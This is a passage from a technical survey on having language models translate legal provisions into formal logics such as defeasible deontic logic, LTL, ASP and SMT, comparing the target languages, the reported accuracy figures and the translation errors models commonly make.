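A is the collection of personal data, B is the destruction of that data, C is a court order, and D is the collection of medical data. The formula picks out runs, including the company's, in which at some point without a court order someone either collects medical data, or collects personal data and never destroys the personal data.

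Alechina and colleagues are right that LTL can sort the runs, and each run satisfies exactly one of their three formulas. However, the Act's rule on medical data depends on a permission, which they replaced by hand with the court order it was based on. If an amendment created a second way to get permission, someone would have to rewrite all three formulas. LTL therefore works well for checking a log or a plan against an agreed list of forbidden patterns, and less well for working out what a supplier must do after a breach.

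### Missing facts in Prolog and answer set programming

In a logic program, the natural approach is to define the grounds for closing and then define a violation as closing without one:

```
mayClose(X)  :- consent(X).
mayClose(X)  :- complied_c(X).
mayClose(X)  :- complied_d(X).
mayClose(X)  :- complied_e(X).
violation(X) :- complaint(X), close(X), not mayClose(X).
```

In the notation of answer set programming (ASP), which differs only slightly from Prolog's, `:-` means "if". *PrologMCP* (2026), which describes a Prolog interface for language models, notes that rules written this way stay close to the surface form of English if-then sentences.

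The word `not` stands for *negation as failure*, so `not mayClose(X)` holds when the solver fails to prove `mayClose(X)`. The program therefore treats anything missing from the file as false. It flags complaint 417 correctly, but it would also flag a complaint whose customer agreed by phone if nobody recorded the call in the file. That may be acceptable here, since a supplier ought to be able to show consent. But the same assumption favours the supplier when nobody logs a closing, because the program then finds no violation.

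In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) use this assumption to evaluate rules from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A fact that is absent from a scenario counts as not established, and any exception that holds defeats the rule. They warn that a positive result need not mean that a company complied, since for a provision about rights, it may show only that someone has the right.

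An auditor may want to know whether a file contains evidence against consent or no evidence about it at all. *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning* (2026) proposes distinguishing these two cases in a layer between the text of a technical standard and the ASP program. In this layer, each fact can have supporting evidence, opposing evidence, both or neither.

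Prolog starts from a question and works backwards through the rules, while an ASP solver computes *stable models*, which are sets of atoms that the program justifies without circular support. A program can have several stable models. If two rules each apply unless the other does, the first rule applies in one stable model and the second in another. The answer then depends on whether it must hold in every model or in at least one. DDL derives neither of two conflicting obligations if they have equal strength.

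### Possible breaches in SMT

Unlike plain SAT solvers, SMT solvers also handle arithmetic. To check a case, an auditor enters the facts and adds a description of a breach:

```
close ∧ ¬(consent ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e)
```

If the solver reports an inconsistency, the supplier cannot have broken the clause. If it finds the formulas consistent, a breach is possible but not yet certain, because the solver can make an unmentioned atom false. A second query, `close ∧ (consent ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e)`, tests whether the supplier could have complied. For complaint 417, the facts rule out all four grounds, so only the breach is consistent. When the file doesn't mention consent, both queries succeed and the auditor knows that the file leaves the question open, whereas the logic program would have reported a violation.

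Arithmetic can also handle dates. If the encoder replaces `consent` with the condition that consent was given no later than closing, the solver catches complaint 418.

Exceptions are awkward in SMT because it is *monotonic*, which means that adding information never removes a conclusion. A later rule therefore can't override an earlier one, and every exception has to be written into the original formula. When the regulator adds a ground for closing, someone has to edit that formula. The formula also doesn't express the obligation itself, only what a breach would look like.

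### Languages made for legal texts

LegalRuleML, one of several languages designed specifically for law, is a format for storing and exchanging rules, standardized by the industry body OASIS. Its XML tags record whether a rule defines a concept or imposes a duty, whether it is defeasible, which rule overrides it and which article it comes from. LegalRuleML prescribes no method for drawing conclusions from the rules, so a program must convert them first.

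Governatori, Palmirani and Asif present a converter from a subset of LegalRuleML to DDL in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language into Formal Representations* (2025), from a workshop known as NLL2FR. In this subset, for example, conditions may combine atoms with "and" and simple uses of "or", and a conclusion may be an ordered list of duties, each of which takes effect when the previous one is breached. An ASP solver then runs the result. They report that recent work finds stable models unsuitable for reasoning about norms, so the ASP program encodes DDL's own proof procedure.

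Their test case is the Australian law on spent convictions, under which an old conviction disappears from public view after a waiting period. For someone dealt with as a minor, the period is five years from the day of conviction. The formalization has an atom `fiveYearsElapsed`, which takes the date as an argument, and something outside these rules has to count the years. (In the printed DDL version the atom is `fiveYearElapsed`, without the s, and `minorAtConviction` has become `minor`. A solver would treat the different spellings as unrelated atoms.)

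Input/output logic represents a norm by pairing a condition (the input) with what becomes obligatory when that condition holds (the output). The norm itself is neither true nor false. The "reified" version also gives events and states names so that rules can refer to them. DAPRECO, a knowledge base that experts built largely by hand, contains hundreds of GDPR rules in this logic, stored as LegalRuleML. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as an authoritative example of correct formalization.

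*Compliance checking in reified IO logic via SHACL* (2021) encodes such rules in SHACL, a web standard for validating linked data, so that a company could check records it already keeps in that form. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) reports that some norms need totals or calculations with time, which the query language SPARQL supports but SHACL's simplest kind of rule does not.

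Other languages are designed for the people who have to write or read the rules. Catala is a programming language for statutes that compute something, such as a tax or a benefit. PROLEG, a Japanese descendant of Prolog, separates exceptions from negation as failure, so a program can show which party has to prove what. In the complaint clause, it would make explicit that the supplier has to prove consent. Symboleo and similar languages are for contracts.

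Logical English restricts English grammar so that every sentence has exactly one translation into logic. A rule in this style might read "a supplier may close a complaint if the consumer consents". A lawyer can check that without training. But because it reads like ordinary English, many readers will take "if" to mean "only if", a restriction the solver does not add.

### Experiments that change only the target language

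How well models write each language is a separate matter from what the language can express. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, had seven models translate generated deduction puzzles into four languages and compared the solvers' answers with the correct ones. They averaged the results over eight prompt styles:

- 65.3% for first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some", in textbook symbols
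- 60.4% for the same logic in the notation of NLTK, a Python library
- 53.9% for ASP
- 45.8% for Pyke, another logic programming language

The top two use the same logic and the same prover, so any real difference between them must come from the notation. But the standard errors are 2.5 and 2.9 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The ranking also depended heavily on the model. Llama 8B averaged 55% with NLTK and 7% with ASP, while DeepSeek-R1, given enough room to reason, did best with ASP, at 89%.

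These puzzles did not test legal exceptions. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, included tasks built around defaults and conflicting rules. Five models wrote programs in ASP or SMT under the same general instructions and could revise them after seeing the solver's output. The average accuracy, in percent, was:

| Task | ASP | SMT |
|---|---|---|
| Logic-grid puzzles, hard | 75.2 | 84.0 |
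| Logic-grid puzzles, mixed sizes up to 12×12 | 56.2 | 72.2 |
| Sudoku variants | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| Planning | 53.2 | 60.6 |
| Defaults and exceptions: true in every model? | 92.9 | 35.8 |
| Defaults and exceptions: true in some model? | 84.3 | 35.0 |
| Conflicting rules with stated priorities | 82.1 | 60.1 |

On defaults and exceptions, SMT barely beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. It also did worse than using no solver, since the same models averaged 59.0% and 52.9% on these two tasks when they answered directly. Most of the SMT programs returned "unknown". An SMT solver can't conclude A from a rule of the form "A if B, unless C" when it has no information about C.

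A coder can still use SMT for norms with exceptions by listing the exceptions in the formula, as in the complaint clause, and stating explicitly that unlisted facts are false. The models mostly failed to do this without being told. Ishay and Lee, who have worked on ASP with language models for years, call the comparison preliminary.

They attribute SMT's lead on puzzles to training data, which probably contain far more SMT code than ASP code. That kind of disadvantage is easy to fix. An ASP guide of about 2,600 tokens (the word fragments that models process) raised ASP's average on the puzzles and planning tasks from 61.4% to 73.1%, above SMT's 69.2% without a guide. A guide more than eight times as long raised it only to 70.0%.

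Sileno and Marino, also in the NLL2FR proceedings, tested a task closer to law. Four models translated 48 short normative scenarios into ODRL, a web standard for usage rights, or DCPL, a research language that Sileno co-designed. Neither language has a dedicated solver, so the models translated each result back into English and then into the formal language again. For all four models, the original and back-translated English texts were more similar with DCPL than with ODRL. With GPT-5 mini, for instance, the scores were 0.82 and 0.64, where 1 means the same. The similarity between the two formal versions did not consistently favor DCPL, and with GPT-4.1 mini it was higher for ODRL (0.44 against 0.34). High similarity is weak evidence of a correct translation, because a model could keep the original wording in the labels and still get the logic wrong.

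None of these experiments translated the same legal provisions into DDL, LTL, Prolog and SMT, so they don't show which of the four is best for legal work. They do suggest that a model should translate into a language with built-in exceptions when the text has many "unless" clauses, and that a short syntax guide is worth including.

### Choosing a language

Mensfelt and colleagues give two criteria for a target language. It must be able to represent everything relevant in the source text, and it must support the intended reasoning with available tools that finish in reasonable time. For a norm, it helps to start from the question the system has to answer. DDL suits "What must the supplier do now?", LTL suits "Did these events happen in a permitted order?", and SMT suits "Could any case satisfy both clauses?"

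Speed is rarely a problem for a single clause, but it can be for a whole code. Governatori and colleagues proved that reasoning in their version of DDL takes time proportional to the size of the rule set, whereas ASP and SMT problems can take exponentially longer as they grow. Missing facts also add to the computation. In the four-valued representation for technical standards, checking fixed evidence takes polynomial time, but questions about every way of filling in missing evidence belong to much harder classes (NP and coNP).

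LTL has mature model checkers from hardware and software verification, ASP has the solver Clingo, and SMT has Z3. DDL has an open-source implementation but a much smaller community. Readability is harder to judge than tool support. Fewer than half of the people whom Cristani and colleagues trained in DDL went on to code accurately, even though its if-then rules look simple.

A system can also combine languages. For example, it can compute dates and amounts in ordinary code and pass the results to DDL as atoms. The table compares the four versions of the complaint clause as written above, without any such additions.

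| | DDL | LTL | Prolog / ASP | SMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | Separate rules with priorities | Inside the formula | Through negation as failure | Inside the formula |
| Order of events | Needs dated atoms | Built in | Needs dated atoms | Needs times as numbers |
| Amounts and dates | Computed outside the rules | Poor | Good | Very good |
| Closed, and no record of consent | Breach | Breach, if the log counts as complete | Breach | Open question |
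| After a breach | The duty still stands | The run is unacceptable | An atom marks the violation | The breach is consistent with the facts |
| Best suited to | Duties with exceptions and remedies | Logs and plans | Eligibility, definitions, amounts | Contradictions, thresholds, incomplete files |

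## How is the translation done, and how accurate is it?

Once someone has chosen a target language, the translation itself usually takes six steps:

1. Cut the text into pieces short enough to translate one at a time.
2. Name the atoms that each piece needs.
3. Decide which acts are obligatory, permitted or forbidden.
4. Join the atoms into rules.
5. Load the rules into a parser or solver to see whether they are well formed.
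6. Repair whatever failed, by hand or by returning the error to the model.

One prompt can cover steps 2 to 4, and some experiments stop after step 4. Horner and colleagues worked mainly on the first four steps, using the Australian code that contains the complaint clause. All the scores given here for their study come from the first published version, in the proceedings of a 2025 workshop. A revision of 31 December 2025 adds a refinement step and newer models. It also uses a new success metric and assesses errors more strictly, so its scores are not comparable with those from the first version.

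### Snippets and the prompt

An article of the Code can run to four or five pages, and a model translating all of it at once may miss details. Horner and colleagues therefore had DeepSeek-R1 cut the text into "law snippets". If the snippets are very short, however, the model has too little context to use the same atom for the same thing throughout. As a compromise, they told the model to split lists of more than two items and leave shorter lists whole.

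A list item also has to be read with the text above it. In one of the study's examples, the item mentions only advising consumers of the resolution of their complaint. The "must" that makes this a duty appears three levels higher, so the snippet repeats the text from those higher levels.

The best prompt gives the model four numbered steps: define the atoms, set out the if-then structure, identify the modalities, and write the rules in DDL. It also tells the model to write "or" as separate rules, give each rule one conclusion, never repeat the conclusion in the precondition, and break up compound atoms, so that `urgentComplaint(X)` becomes `complaint(X), urgent(X)`. Horner and colleagues also told the model that most preconditions would contain `complaint(X)`, a hint that would need rewriting for any other subject.

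Three solved examples follow, all from other parts of the Code's chapter on complaints. The longest is a confidentiality clause. Suppliers that are not subject to the Privacy Act must ensure that nobody discloses personal information about a complaint, except as required to manage a complaint with the TIO (the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman) or with the consumer's express consent. The model solution is:

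```
complaintHandlingProcess(X), personalInformation(X),
  -subjectPrivacyAct(X)                    ⇒ [O] -discloseInformation(X)
personalInformation(X), requestFromTIO(X)  ⇒ [O] discloseInformation(X)
consentDisclosurePersonalInformation(X)    ⇒ [P] discloseInformation(X)
```

The minus sign means "not". Even this solution is debatable, because its second rule requires the supplier to disclose information when the Ombudsman asks, whereas the most natural reading of the clause only exempts such disclosures from the ban.

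The solution also doesn't specify which rule prevails, so if the consumer consents, a DDL solver derives neither the ban nor the permission. Horner and colleagues left the superiority relation, which ranks conflicting rules, out of the study because it rarely occurred in their dataset. Their accuracy figures therefore don't measure whether a model can set priorities between rules, although the ability to express those priorities is a major reason to use DDL.

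### Six questions and a score

To judge the output, Horner and colleagues asked six yes/no questions. Q1 is about the snippet as a whole, and the others are about each rule:

- Q1: Do the rules cover everything in the text?
- Q2: Is the rule syntactically valid and not redundant?
- Q3: Does the text support what the rule means?
- Q4: Are the modality and any negations right?
- Q5: Does the precondition have the right atoms, with none missing and none to spare?
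- Q6: Are the atom names clear, and does the rule reuse existing ones where it should?

A rule that fails one question automatically fails all the later ones. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, and *n* rules in the snippet, the success score is

```
S = m × (1/n) × Σ (Q2 + Q3 + Q4 + Q5 + Q6) / 5

m = 1 if Q1 is satisfied, 0.5 if not
```

where the sum runs over the *n* rules. Take an invented snippet: "A supplier must acknowledge a complaint made by phone at once, must not charge a fee for handling any complaint, and must keep a record of every complaint." Suppose that a model returns two rules:

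```
complaint(X), madeByPhone(X) ⇒ [O] acknowledgeAtOnce(X)
complaint(X), madeByPhone(X) ⇒ [F] chargeFee(X)
```

The first rule passes all five questions and scores 5/5. The second bans fees only for complaints made by phone, so it fails Q5 and with it Q6, and scores 3/5. The average is 0.8. The duty to keep records is missing altogether, which halves the result:

```
S = 0.5 × (1/2) × (5/5 + 3/5) = 0.4
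```

Horner and colleagues also report a stricter score, which is 1 for a snippet if S is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise. It is the better guide for anyone who wants to run the rules. For example, the complaint clause translated as four permissions and no ban would fail Q1 but could pass everything else, for an S of 0.5, even though those four rules would never detect an illegal closure.

### What helped and what didn't

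Horner and colleagues tested the translation on 22 snippets from clauses 8.2.1(a) to (c) of the Code. They scored the output with the six questions and also compared it with a gold standard, in which they counted 52 rules for these clauses. In the table, "right conclusion" is the number of generated rules whose conclusion matches that of a gold rule in meaning. A full match also has the right precondition. Precision is the share of generated rules that match in full, and recall is the share of the 52 gold rules that the model found.

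| Set-up | Model | Rules written | Right conclusion | Full match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One snippet at a time | o3 | 57 | 44 | 36 | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| | o4-mini | 51 | 39 | 30 | 58.8% | 57.7% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 47 | 42 | 31 | 66.0% | 59.6% |
| | GPT-4o | 47 | 42 | 32 | 68.1% | 61.5% |
| All snippets at once | o4-mini | 47 | 41 | 36 | 76.6% | 69.2% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 31 | 27 | 23 | 74.2% | 44.2% |
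| | GPT-4o | 36 | 30 | 29 | 80.6% | 55.8% |
| Fine-tuned, one pass | GPT-4o, settings 1 | 33 | 30 | 24 | 72.7% | 46.2% |
| | GPT-4o, settings 2 | 45 | 41 | 36 | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| | GPT-4o, settings 3 | 45 | 42 | 35 | 77.8% | 67.3% |
| Two stages | R1, then R1 | 44 | 36 | 27 | 61.4% | 51.9% |
| | R1, then GPT-4o | 44 | 36 | 29 | 65.9% | 55.8% |

The best overall result is the fine-tuned GPT-4o with the second group of settings. Of its 45 rules, 36 matched in full, five had the right conclusion but the wrong precondition, and four had a conclusion with no counterpart in the gold standard. (Horner and colleagues credit the highest precision, 80.56%, to a fine-tuned model, but in their own results it belongs to the untuned GPT-4o working on all snippets at once.)

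The remaining errors were in choosing the atoms and putting the right ones in each precondition. The modality labels were all correct in every configuration, although an early version of the prompt had produced a *duty* to close a complaint once the consumer consented. The Code's drafting makes the modalities easy to label, since the solved examples all contain a "must". In Park and colleagues' experiments, models failed to recognize duties mostly when such a word was missing.

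Fine-tuning means further training on examples of the task, here the dataset's 44 snippets from other sections. With the right settings, it raised GPT-4o's full matches from 32 to 36, but with the settings OpenAI's platform chose automatically, the count fell to 24. Smaller learning steps and larger batches helped. Even with those changes, scores were best after one pass through the snippets and fell with further passes, because the model was starting to memorize them.

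The gain of four rules may be overstated, because Horner and colleagues seem to have used the test snippets to choose the settings and the number of passes. The prompt has the same problem, because they added the ban on repeating the conclusion in the precondition after a model made that mistake on the complaint clause, which is in the test section.

Horner and colleagues tried three ways of showing the model more than one snippet, hoping it would reuse atoms. Adding the full history of earlier snippets and their translations slightly lowered the success scores. Giving the model only a list of the atoms used so far increased reuse, but the model used them where they did not belong, so the researchers dropped the idea. The third way was to put all the snippets into one prompt. DeepSeek-R1 then merged facts that needed separate rules and wrote 31 rules, down from 47, but o4-mini went from 30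 full matches to 36, as many as the best fine-tuned model, without any fine-tuning.

In the two-stage version, one model extracts the atoms with a short description of each, and a second model writes the rules from the text and that list. This version did worse than a single prompt. DeepSeek-R1 used 56 of the gold standard's 69 atoms when it chose them while writing the rules, and 49 when it had to list them first. Changing the second model made little difference, so Horner and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from extracting the atoms.

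*Know Your Limits* (June 2026), a study that translated legal text into first-order logic, also names autoformalization as the main bottleneck. It suggests dividing the work among specialized agents for selecting clauses, designing predicates, translating and verifying, and mapping synonyms to one standard name using a legal ontology, a structured vocabulary of legal concepts. Horner and colleagues' results favour the second suggestion, because dividing the work reduced their accuracy and inconsistent names were among their most persistent problems. For example, o3 used 93 atoms for text that the gold standard covers with 69.

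### Compared with hand-written parsing rules

Dragoni and colleagues' 2016 system, which used linguistic rules and no language model, translated the same part of the Code. Of its 41 rules, 24 fully matched the gold standard, for a precision of 58.5% and a recall of 66.7%. The best fine-tuned GPT-4o reached 80.0% precision and 69.2% recall.

The two pairs of figures have different denominators. Dragoni and colleagues counted 36 rules and 65 atoms in the gold standard, while Horner and colleagues counted 52 rules and 69 atoms in the same clauses. Horner and colleagues report the discrepancy but don't resolve it. Against 52 rules, the older system's 24 matches would be a recall of only 46%. But some of its other 17 rules might then have matched too, so converting one score into the other would require redoing the comparison.

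The older system scored higher than the best language model on some of the published measures. It found 90.8% of the atoms, compared with 84.1% for the model, and produced a counterpart with the right conclusion for 91.7% of the gold rules, compared with 84.6%. Its modality labels were slightly less accurate, with 47 of 49 correct.

Both comparisons also penalize a system for being more detailed than the gold standard, since each gold rule can match only one generated rule. Horner and colleagues say the two approaches perform similarly. The language models' clearer advantage is that they take less work to set up, because a prompt with three examples replaced a hand-built parser.

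### Traffic rules in four stages

Another way to improve the translation is to make the model spell out what the text takes for granted. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* for 20 German traffic rules about the solid white line. The rules come from court decisions that interpret the Road Traffic Act, and they keep the courts' phrasing, translated into English. The paper went online in September 2026 but belongs to the December 2025 NLL2FR workshop, whose proceedings Satoh, Borges and colleagues (2025) edited. The paper uses only GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025.

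One prompt takes the model through all four stages. Rule 1 of the set, which illustrates the stages, forbids a driver on a road with a solid white line to use the oncoming lane when overtaking.

First, the model extracts the roles. The agent is the driver, the main action is overtaking, the method is using the oncoming lane, the condition is the white line, the modality is prohibition, and there is no exception. It also lists implicit facts, such as that the road has at least two lanes and that the line separates opposing traffic. Second, it describes the scene in a few sentences, with a slower vehicle ahead and a line the driver would have to cross. Third, it writes the rule in Prolog, with a short explanation. The rule prohibits overtaking if seven conditions hold: the driver is in one lane, the vehicle ahead is in the same lane, a second lane is next to it, the second lane carries oncoming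 traffic, a line separates the two lanes, the line is solid and white, and the driver overtakes by using the second lane.

Fourth, it puts everything into a fixed format, so that a reviewer can trace each condition to a role or an implicit fact. The conditions that both vehicles start in the same lane and that the two lanes are adjacent aren't in the original sentence; they come from the first two stages. The last condition limits the ban to overtaking that uses the oncoming lane.

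Zin and colleagues compared this with two simpler prompts that each contained 19 solved examples and asked for code without explanation. One used the rules in ordinary English, and the other used a loose form of Logical English. All three methods could use a list of 60 existing predicates, so people had already done much of the work that Horner and colleagues found hardest. A translation counted as correct if it ran and human assessors judged it faithful to the rule.

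| Method | Solved examples | Correct, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages | 0 | 15 (75%) |
| Ordinary English to Prolog | 19 | 12 (60%) |
| Logical English to Prolog | 19 | 11 (55%) |

The four-stage prompt produced correct translations of four rules that the prompt in ordinary English got wrong (2, 9, 13 and 18), but it got one rule wrong that the ordinary English prompt got right (19). A four-to-one split could easily be chance (sign test, p ≈ 0.38), so Zin and colleagues' claim that structured prompts "substantially" improve reliability is stronger than results from 20 rules can support.

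The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the four-stage prompt's structure, because that prompt lets the model write at length before it produces code, while the other prompts forbid explanations. GPT-4.1 does not reason at length unless prompted to, so some or all of the gain may come from the extra writing. Newer reasoning models reason at length by default and might gain less from the prompt.

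All three methods failed on rules 5, 17 and 20, which are unusual norms. Rule 5 forbids a driver even to start overtaking when the lane is too narrow to overtake without crossing the line. Rule 17 states that crossing the line does not also violate a separate ban on overtaking. Rule 20 allows a pedestrian to trust that no vehicle is coming from the left on the oncoming lane. Rules 17 and 20 don't tell a driver what to do, and a template with an agent, an action and a modality has no obvious place for a relation between two prohibitions or for what someone else may rely on.

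The generated rules captured many "unless" exceptions, but again they did not consistently establish which of two conflicting norms takes precedence.

The 75% is not directly comparable with Horner and colleagues' 80%, because the first is the share of traffic rules that assessors accepted and the second is the share of generated DDL rules that match an expert's. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (October 2026), a survey of translation into first-order logic, does not rank methods or models across papers because, it argues, such comparisons are unreliable without standard evaluation protocols.

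### Checking and repairing the output

Checking syntax is the easiest step to automate. A parser finds a missing bracket, and the model can correct it from the error message. Some systems also run the candidate rules. Nguyen and colleagues describe a design in which a model extracts Prolog rules from legal text and a logic engine executes them to look for inconsistencies. They object that it treats verification as a technical problem rather than a legal one.

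*Law And Order* (October 2026), a paper on formalizing tax law, similarly points out that a program can compile and still encode a different rule from the statute's. The second rule of the confidentiality example arguably has this problem.

Repairing such an error requires some sign that the meaning is wrong. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (April 2026) gets one by translating the text into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. A program then checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they aren't, the system tries to work out which of the three translations went wrong, redoes it and checks again, up to a set number of times. The paper tests this method on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and on a set of wildlife regulations.

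Horner and colleagues proposed a repair step for another reason. Their models translated each snippet acceptably but did not connect the snippets, so a clause that refers to another clause could end up with a condition that no rule ever satisfies. The proposed step would follow the first translation and make references consistent. The December revision includes a refinement step.

The models behind these accuracy figures date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may well do better, but that isn't certain, because o3, a reasoning model, found more of the gold rules than the older GPT-4o but also wrote more rules that matched none of them. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (May 2026), nine newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, formalized provisions of EU law. The study compares their formalizations by the decisions they lead to, so two versions can agree even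 if they use different atoms and a different number of rules.

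## Which mistakes do models repeat?

A model that reasons about a whole case often applies the wrong provision, but one that translates a single clause already has the right provision, so its errors are in the rule's conclusion, precondition or atoms. Horner and colleagues give examples of most of these errors, and their counts show roughly how common they are. Working one snippet at a time, four models wrote 202 rules for the Australian complaints code. Of those, 38 had the right conclusion but the wrong precondition, and 35 had a conclusion with no counterpart in the gold standard. Some of the 35 may be defensible, because the gold standard omits parts of the code.

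### Errors in the conclusion

A translation of the complaint clause that includes the four permissions but omits the ban is missing a default, and this error lets the closing of complaint 417 pass. Horner and colleagues check for completeness first because a model could otherwise score well by formalizing only the easy parts of a clause.

Models have also turned a permission into a duty. The clause allows a supplier to close a complaint if the customer consents:

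```
faulty:   complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) ⇒ [O] closeComplaint(X)
correct:  complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)
```

Suppose a customer agrees that the supplier may close the complaint, and the supplier keeps it open until a promised refund arrives. The clause allows this, but under the faulty rule it breaches a duty to close. Closing the complaint at once complies with both versions, so testing the rule only on closed complaints will miss the error.

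### Errors in the precondition

Some models joined conditions with "and" where the text has "or". Horner and colleagues describe this error but print no example. Clause 8.2.1(b) could illustrate it, since it requires a supplier to explain how it prioritizes complaints if a consumer is unhappy with the timeframes or wants the complaint treated as urgent.

```
faulty:   dissatisfiedTimeframe(X), requestsUrgent(X) ⇒ [O] informPrioritisation(X)

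correct:  dissatisfiedTimeframe(X) ⇒ [O] informPrioritisation(X)
          requestsUrgent(X)        ⇒ [O] informPrioritisation(X)
```

If a customer asks for urgent treatment without objecting to the timeframes, and the supplier explains nothing, the supplier has broken the clause, but the faulty rule does not apply to this case.

The experts who wrote the gold standard made a similar mistake with this clause. They included the duty to consumers who are unhappy with the timeframes but left out the duty to those who ask for urgency. Some models wrote the missing rules, which counted as errors in the comparison with the gold standard.

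A missing precondition makes a rule too broad. The confidentiality clause from the prompt's solved examples covers only suppliers that are not subject to the Privacy Act, and a careless translation might drop that limit:

```
faulty:   complaintHandlingProcess(X), personalInformation(X)
            ⇒ [O] -discloseInformation(X)
correct:  complaintHandlingProcess(X), personalInformation(X), -subjectPrivacyAct(X)
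            ⇒ [O] -discloseInformation(X)
```

A supplier that is subject to the Act and discloses information as the Act allows would then appear to breach the Code.

Surplus preconditions make a rule too narrow, as in the long version of the closing ban, which never applies if the complaint file doesn't mention consent. One early translation of the same clause also repeated its own conclusion:

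```
faulty:   closeComplaint(X), -consent(X), -clausesCDEComplied(X)
            ⇒ [O] closeComplaint(X)
correct:  complaint(X) ⇒ [O] -closeComplaint(X)
```

Horner and colleagues rejected the rule for this repetition but don't mention a worse fault. The rule obliges the supplier to close a complaint when no ground for closing exists, the opposite of what the clause requires. Under this rule, the supplier that closed complaint 417 would have done its duty. Their scoring stops at the first failed question, so when a rule fails for a syntax error, the results don't show whether it also reverses a duty.

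### Errors in the atoms

A model can also invent a condition. In one experiment the complaint clause came back with these two rules:

```
faulty:   informResolution(X)   ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)
          informNoResolution(X) ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)
correct:  complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)
          (and the three permissions for clauses (c), (d) and (e))
```

Neither atom is related to the clause. A supplier could tell a customer that it won't resolve the complaint and then close the complaint, which the clause forbids unless one of the four grounds holds. The name `informResolution(X)` also appears in a solved example in the best prompt, so the model may have copied it from there.

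Using several names for one fact is harmless within a snippet but breaks the connections between snippets. The gold standard always uses `resolvable15Days(X)`, while most models produced variants such as `resolveIn15Days(X)`, `resolvedBy15Days(X)` and `cannotResolveIn15Days(X)`. Take an invented pair of provisions, under which a complaint that awaits spare parts counts as not resolvable within 15 days, and the supplier must explain the delay for any such complaint:

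```
faulty:   awaitingParts(X)     ⇒ cannotResolveIn15Days(X)
          -resolvable15Days(X) ⇒ [O] explainDelay(X)

correct:  awaitingParts(X)     ⇒ -resolvable15Days(X)
          -resolvable15Days(X) ⇒ [O] explainDelay(X)
```

If the supplier is waiting for parts and explains nothing, a breach shows up only in the correct version. Horner and colleagues suggest a separate step in which a model groups similar atoms and decides which to merge. The merging would need care, because "resolvable" and "resolved" are different facts, and the "cannot" version is a negation.

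People have the same trouble when they work separately. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into DDL. Even when compared by meaning, only about half of their terms and 3% of their rules matched. After the coders settled on a shared vocabulary, matches by meaning rose to 85% for terms and 26–53% for rules.

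References between clauses fail in much the same way. The models created an atom for compliance with clause (c) but never used it again when they translated (c) itself. If (c) resembles the matching paragraph of the 2018 standard, the repair would be a rule along these lines:

```
faulty:   clause8.2.1.c.complied(X) ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)

correct:  the same rule, plus
          toldAboutEscalation(X), toldAboutDisputeResolution(X)
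            ⇒ clause8.2.1.c.complied(X)
```

A supplier that complies with (c) and then closes the complaint has done nothing wrong, but the faulty version still prohibits this. Showing the models several snippets at once did not solve the problem. Better prompts stopped the models from repeating the conclusion and writing the permission as a duty, but unconnected references and inconsistent names remained.

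### Denying an "if"

The logical form of some sentences depends on context, so no fixed pattern can translate them. In *Catch the Platypus!*, Steffes and Sasdelli (2026) call these "platypus sentences", after the egg-laying mammal. They tested one type, the denial of a conditional, and published the results in the NLL2FR proceedings in December 2025 and later in a journal version.

In propositional logic, P → Q is false only if P is true and Q is false. The formula ¬(P → Q) therefore asserts both P and ¬Q, which is much more than people usually mean when they answer "no" to a question with "if". Steffes and Sasdelli wrote four short dialogues to show the difference:

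1. Bob asks whether a birthday poem would make Eve happy. Alice says no, because Eve hates poems. She means that a poem would make Eve unhappy, or P → ¬Q.
2. An attorney asks whether being at the crime scene implies guilt, and the judge says no. The attorney concludes that the client, who was there, is innocent. But the judge has only declined to infer guilt, so the right formula is one that is true in every case and proves nothing.
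3. Bob thinks that if Tweety is a bird, it must be able to fly. Alice says no, Tweety is a penguin. Here ¬(P → Q) is correct, because Tweety is a bird and can't fly.
4. Bob thinks that if a platypus is a mammal, it can't lay eggs. Alice, who has just said that it does, says that this is not true. The correct formula is ¬(P → ¬Q).

GPT-5, Llama 3.3 and LogicLinguist, a translation tool built on GPT-4o, received the dialogues. The simple prompt was an instruction to write formulas in propositional logic. The extended prompt added a warning to pay special attention to negated implications and check their validity.

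| Dialogue | Prompt | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 | LogicLinguist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | Simple | ¬(P → Q) | ¬(Q ∧ ¬Q) | ¬(P → Q) |
| | Extended | Correct | ¬(P → Q) | Correct |
| Crime scene | Simple | ¬(P → Q) | ¬(P → Q) | ¬(P → Q) |
| | Extended | ¬(P → Q) | ¬(P → Q) | ¬(P → Q) |
| Penguin | Simple | Correct | ¬Q | ¬P |
| | Extended | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Platypus | Simple | Correct | Correct | Correct |
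| | Extended | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The warning raised the number of correct answers from four out of 12 to eight. With the simple prompt, GPT-5 put a negation sign in front of the conditional all four times, which happened to be right twice. In the crime scene dialogue, GPT-5 and LogicLinguist both remarked that the judge's answer did not really amount to ¬(P → Q), and then wrote that formula anyway. (Their answer is a little easier to excuse than the table suggests, since the prompt asked for a formula and the correct one is empty.)

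Four dialogues are too few to estimate an error rate, as Steffes and Sasdelli acknowledge, and none of the four is a legal text. But rules do contain denied conditionals. Suppose a phone company's policy says that a late payment does not mean that the company may disconnect the customer:

```
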